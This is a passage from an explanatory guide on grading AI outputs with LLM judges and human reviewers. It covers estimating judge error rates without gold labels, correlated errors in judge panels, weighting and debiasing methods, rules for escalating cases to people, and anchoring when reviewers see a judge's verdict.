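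People are also less likely to notice failures when failures are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, call this the prevalence effect. In their experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Some annotators received feedback on practice images of which 20% showed blasts, while for others the share was 50%. Epping and Caplin conclude that companies can reduce misses by adjusting the share of positive cases in the feedback, asking annotators for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and then recalibrating those probabilities.

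The correction is also less accurate if annotators see the judge's verdicts, as they did on the labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*. The judge's error rates then look lower than they are, so the correction removes too little of the grader error.

### Estimating error rates without gold labels

If no grader is reliable enough to supply the truth, a company can try to estimate every grader's error rates from their labels alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this to deal with errors in patients' medical records. It works as follows:

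1. Start with a guess at each output's true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how common failures are, and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three judges each have an estimated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, and 10% of outputs are bad. If two judges flag an output and one passes it, the two possible explanations have probabilities of

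bad: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128

good: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021

so the output has an 86% chance of being bad. In the next round, it counts as 0.86 of a failure when the method re-estimates each judge's error rates.

With three judges, this can work without any correct answers. The judges can flag an output in eight different patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent numbers, which is enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the failure rate and two error rates for each judge). However, the labels can't establish which of the two groups of outputs is the bad one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the majority vote to decide, which assumes that most judges are right more often than not.

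The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If two of the three judges were copies of one model, they would always agree. The method would then rate both as perfect and count every disagreement as the third judge's error, even if the third was the only accurate one.

Real judges aren't copies, but their errors do overlap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes this to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes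 nine votes worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes

On one of the four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. It did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset and made almost no difference on the other two. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Some of those errors may be fair disagreements, because Kohli chose many items on which people were divided. But the judges' errors overlapped nearly as much on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

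Using judges from different companies would not have solved the problem. Judges from the same family had only slightly more errors in common than judges from different families did, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Shared false alarms are especially harmful when failures are rare. Suppose the shop extends its refund deadline but gives its three judges the old policy, and they all flag the same 400 correct replies. Dawid and Skene's method would count those replies as near-certain failures and estimate the judges' specificity as high. Adding more judges with the same document would only make the result look more certain. An employee who knew the new policy could find the mistake by reading a few of the flagged replies.

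## Combining judges and human reviewers

Companies often combine graders, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. Several judges can vote, or one judge can label most outputs and pass the doubtful or serious ones to people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that combining people and AI helps only if their errors differ and there is a way to exploit the difference.

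### Panels of judges

In 2024, most evaluations with a language-model judge used a single large model such as GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel voted on whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On three sets of questions, its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less.

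GPT-4 trailed partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set to 0.73. The panel also beat its own best member by at most 0.014, and on the third set Haiku alone did slightly better. But the best member varied between sets, so the panel was useful for anyone who didn't know which judge to pick.

Panels should work because the majority outvotes one judge's mistake. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

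0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time. If all three misgrade the same 10% of outputs and their other mistakes are independent, the vote is right about 87% of the time, and adding more judges that also misgrade those outputs cannot raise it above 90%.

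The voting rule also matters. The next table is based on a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 100 of them bad, graded by independent judges that each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Rule for flagging a reply | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 80 | 495 |
| Any of three judges flags it | 99 | 1,412 |
| At least two of three flag it | 90 | 72 |
| All three flag it | 51 | 1 |

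*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries of three judges that reject a model's database code if any judge rejects it, which is the "any of three" rule. This rule suits a company that would rather reject good work than let a failure through. But if the three judges made identical mistakes, every rule for combining their verdicts would give the same result as using one judge.

### Why more judges add little

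Judges on real panels tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, and Kohli calculated that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
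| SNLI (the same task with other texts) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A company needs correct labels to identify the best judge, which was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but a different model on SNLI. With those labels, it could do better by dropping most of the panel. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro alone raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Giving more accurate judges more weight added only 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

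A much larger panel does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on similar tasks. Choosing judges for their differences helped a little. When the researchers replaced up to two of the five or seven most accurate judges with judges ranked 15th or lower, the panels' errors became more varied and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

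People's errors seem to overlap less than judges' errors do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent votes. Kohli drew those labels at random from the 100 collected for each item instead of following ten particular annotators, so the estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable.

### What a mixed panel averages out

Averaging scores from judges in different model families can dilute each judge's bias toward its own family. If one of three judges scores its own family's outputs six points too high and the other two are neutral, the average rises by only two points. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports that a weighted combination of judges reduced such preferences in image captioning without making the scores less accurate.

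Averaging judges' scores can't remove a bias that the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored other models' diagnoses. The three agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers detected this because they had 300 expert scores, which they then used to adjust the jury's scores.

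Adjusting a panel to human labels can also turn it back into something close to a single judge. For the child-safety test CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had three judges score the risk in each reply from 1 to 5, then chose the weights that best matched human labels:

score = 0.70 × Claude Opus 4.6 + 0.25 × GPT-5.4 + 0.05 × Gemini 3.1 Pro

The panel rejects a reply that scores 1.7 or more. A 2 from Opus is enough to reject a reply even if the other two judges give it a 1, but a 5 from Gemini is not. The panel's kappa with parents was 0.55, about the same as the 0.52 between parents, so the weights served their purpose. But because Opus has 70% of the weight, the panel's score retains 70% of any bias Opus has toward Claude models.

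### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Another method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (*UDA*; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains a correction that brings judges closer to agreement. Ten models judged pairs of one another's answers, and each judge's verdicts were used to calculate a separate set of Elo ratings. A small neural network decides how far each verdict should move the ratings. It compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer, since a close resemblance to the judge's own answer may signal self-preference. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten and uses no human labels.

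On 100 new prompts, UDA raised the judges' average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. It also reduced the spread between judges by 63%. The weaker judges gained most, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a very good judge may get slightly worse.

The simple average of the ten judges' original ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89, so a company that already has all ten sets of verdicts could skip the neural network. UDA might be more useful to a company that trains the correction with ten judges and then runs only one in production.

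Because the method trains judges toward their average, it can spread a bias that most of them share. If seven of ten judges reward padding, the average rewards it too, and training will teach the other three to do the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that the consensus may then be a "bias average". Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee better grading. When they removed the comparison with the judge's own answer in one test, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human rankings fell to 0.51, worse than with no correction at all.

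### One judge with bias controls

A company can also spend its money on improving a single judge. Soumik combined a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning and the order swap described earlier. With these controls, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 71.0% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, up from 63.5%, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same controls reached 69.5%, up from 58.0%, at about $0.015.

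Judging 100,000 comparisons would cost about $100 with Flash and $1,500 with the more expensive model. Each agreement figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so Flash may not be the better judge, but there was no sign that spending the extra $1,400 improved agreement. The prices and models date from 2025, so a company would need to repeat the comparison with current ones.

The controls changed agreement with people by less than a point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Some biases grew even in judges whose agreement improved. Flash's preference for padded answers rose from 0.24 to 0.36 on the scale described earlier, and Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. A company still has to test separately for the biases that matter to it.

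### Passing uncertain and serious cases to people

Since people can't read everything, companies need a rule for which outputs to escalate, meaning send to a person.

One rule for combining judges and human reviewers uses the judge's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. A judge with a search engine checked each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common verdict became the label, and the share of runs that gave it became the judge's confidence.

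The judge labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the judge 60.5%. Using people's labels for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the evidence the judge had found, accuracy reached 91.3%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for its good results on the same sentences.

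These figures imply that the judge made about 236 mistakes, including about 125 on sentences it was confident about, which no person reviewed. Those 125 mistakes make up about three quarters of the mistakes that remained in the best version, so better reviewers could have done little more. Sending people many more sentences would not have helped either. With a cut-off above 74%, the combination no longer beat the judge alone, because people took over sentences that the judge handled better.

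Disagreement between judges can also trigger human review. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, including about 251 of the 280 that the majority got wrong. Escalating every disagreement would have sent most of the mistakes to human reviewers, but they would have had to read two thirds of the items, and they would not have seen the 29 that all nine judges got wrong. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so disagreements should be less common in ordinary traffic.

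The severity of a possible error can override both rules. The shoe shop might escalate every flagged reply that could cost a customer more than $200, regardless of the judge's confidence, and escalate those involving smaller sums only when that confidence is low. This protects customers only if the judge flags the faulty reply.

### Checking what the judge passed

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can find the judge's false alarms but not the failures it missed. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 replies misstate the refund policy, and the judge flags 150 of them along with 98 good replies. Staff who read all 248 flagged replies will learn that about 60% of the flags are correct, but they won't find the other 50 failures.

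This can also lead the shop to make its judge worse. If the shop rewrites the judge's prompt to reduce false alarms, the judge might flag only 100 of the failures and 20 good replies. Now 83% of flags are correct and staff have half as much to read, so the change looks like a success, even though the judge misses twice as many failures.

To notice this, the shop needs the random sample of unflagged replies described in the previous section. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five failures before the change and about ten after it. But five failures in the sample would be consistent with anywhere from about 16 to 114 among all the unflagged replies, so the shop may need to combine several weeks of samples to see a change. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed with high confidence, because an escalation rule never sends those to a human reviewer.

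### When reviewers see the judge's verdict

Human review is a much weaker check if people see the judge's verdict first, because an initial value pulls later judgements towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured it with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled excerpts from community discussions by theme. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

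In the main experiment, on 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, people who worked without suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions accepted between 81% and 87% of them, even when the screen stated that the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who worked without suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of those who saw them.

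Anchoring also made the human labels look more trustworthy. All five annotators confirmed 8% of GPT-4's themes when working blind, but up to 38% when they saw suggestions. Anchoring changed the findings too, as blind annotators found one theme, people who based their vaccine decision on data, in four excerpts, while those who saw suggestions found it in 19. The suggestions did not save time, although part of the delay may come from an extra question about how helpful they were.

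The labels were subjective, so some suggestions may have been reasonable readings that people had overlooked. However, expertise does not seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model on transcript topics rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Judges can be anchored too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that showing a judge earlier scores compromises its independence, so panel members should vote without seeing one another's verdicts.

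Reviewers can still see useful facts in a blind review. Jain and colleagues found that people relied on the judge too much when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The benefit faded as people gained experience, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer then made them less accurate.

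In routine reviews, the shoe shop should therefore hide only the judge's label, as it does in its validation test. It should also mix flagged and unflagged replies in one queue, because an employee who knows that a queue contains only flagged replies effectively knows the judge's label. Once the employee has recorded a label, the shop can reveal the judge's label and reasons and let the employee reconsider, which may catch an oversight. The shop should keep both of the employee's labels and use the first to measure the judge's accuracy.
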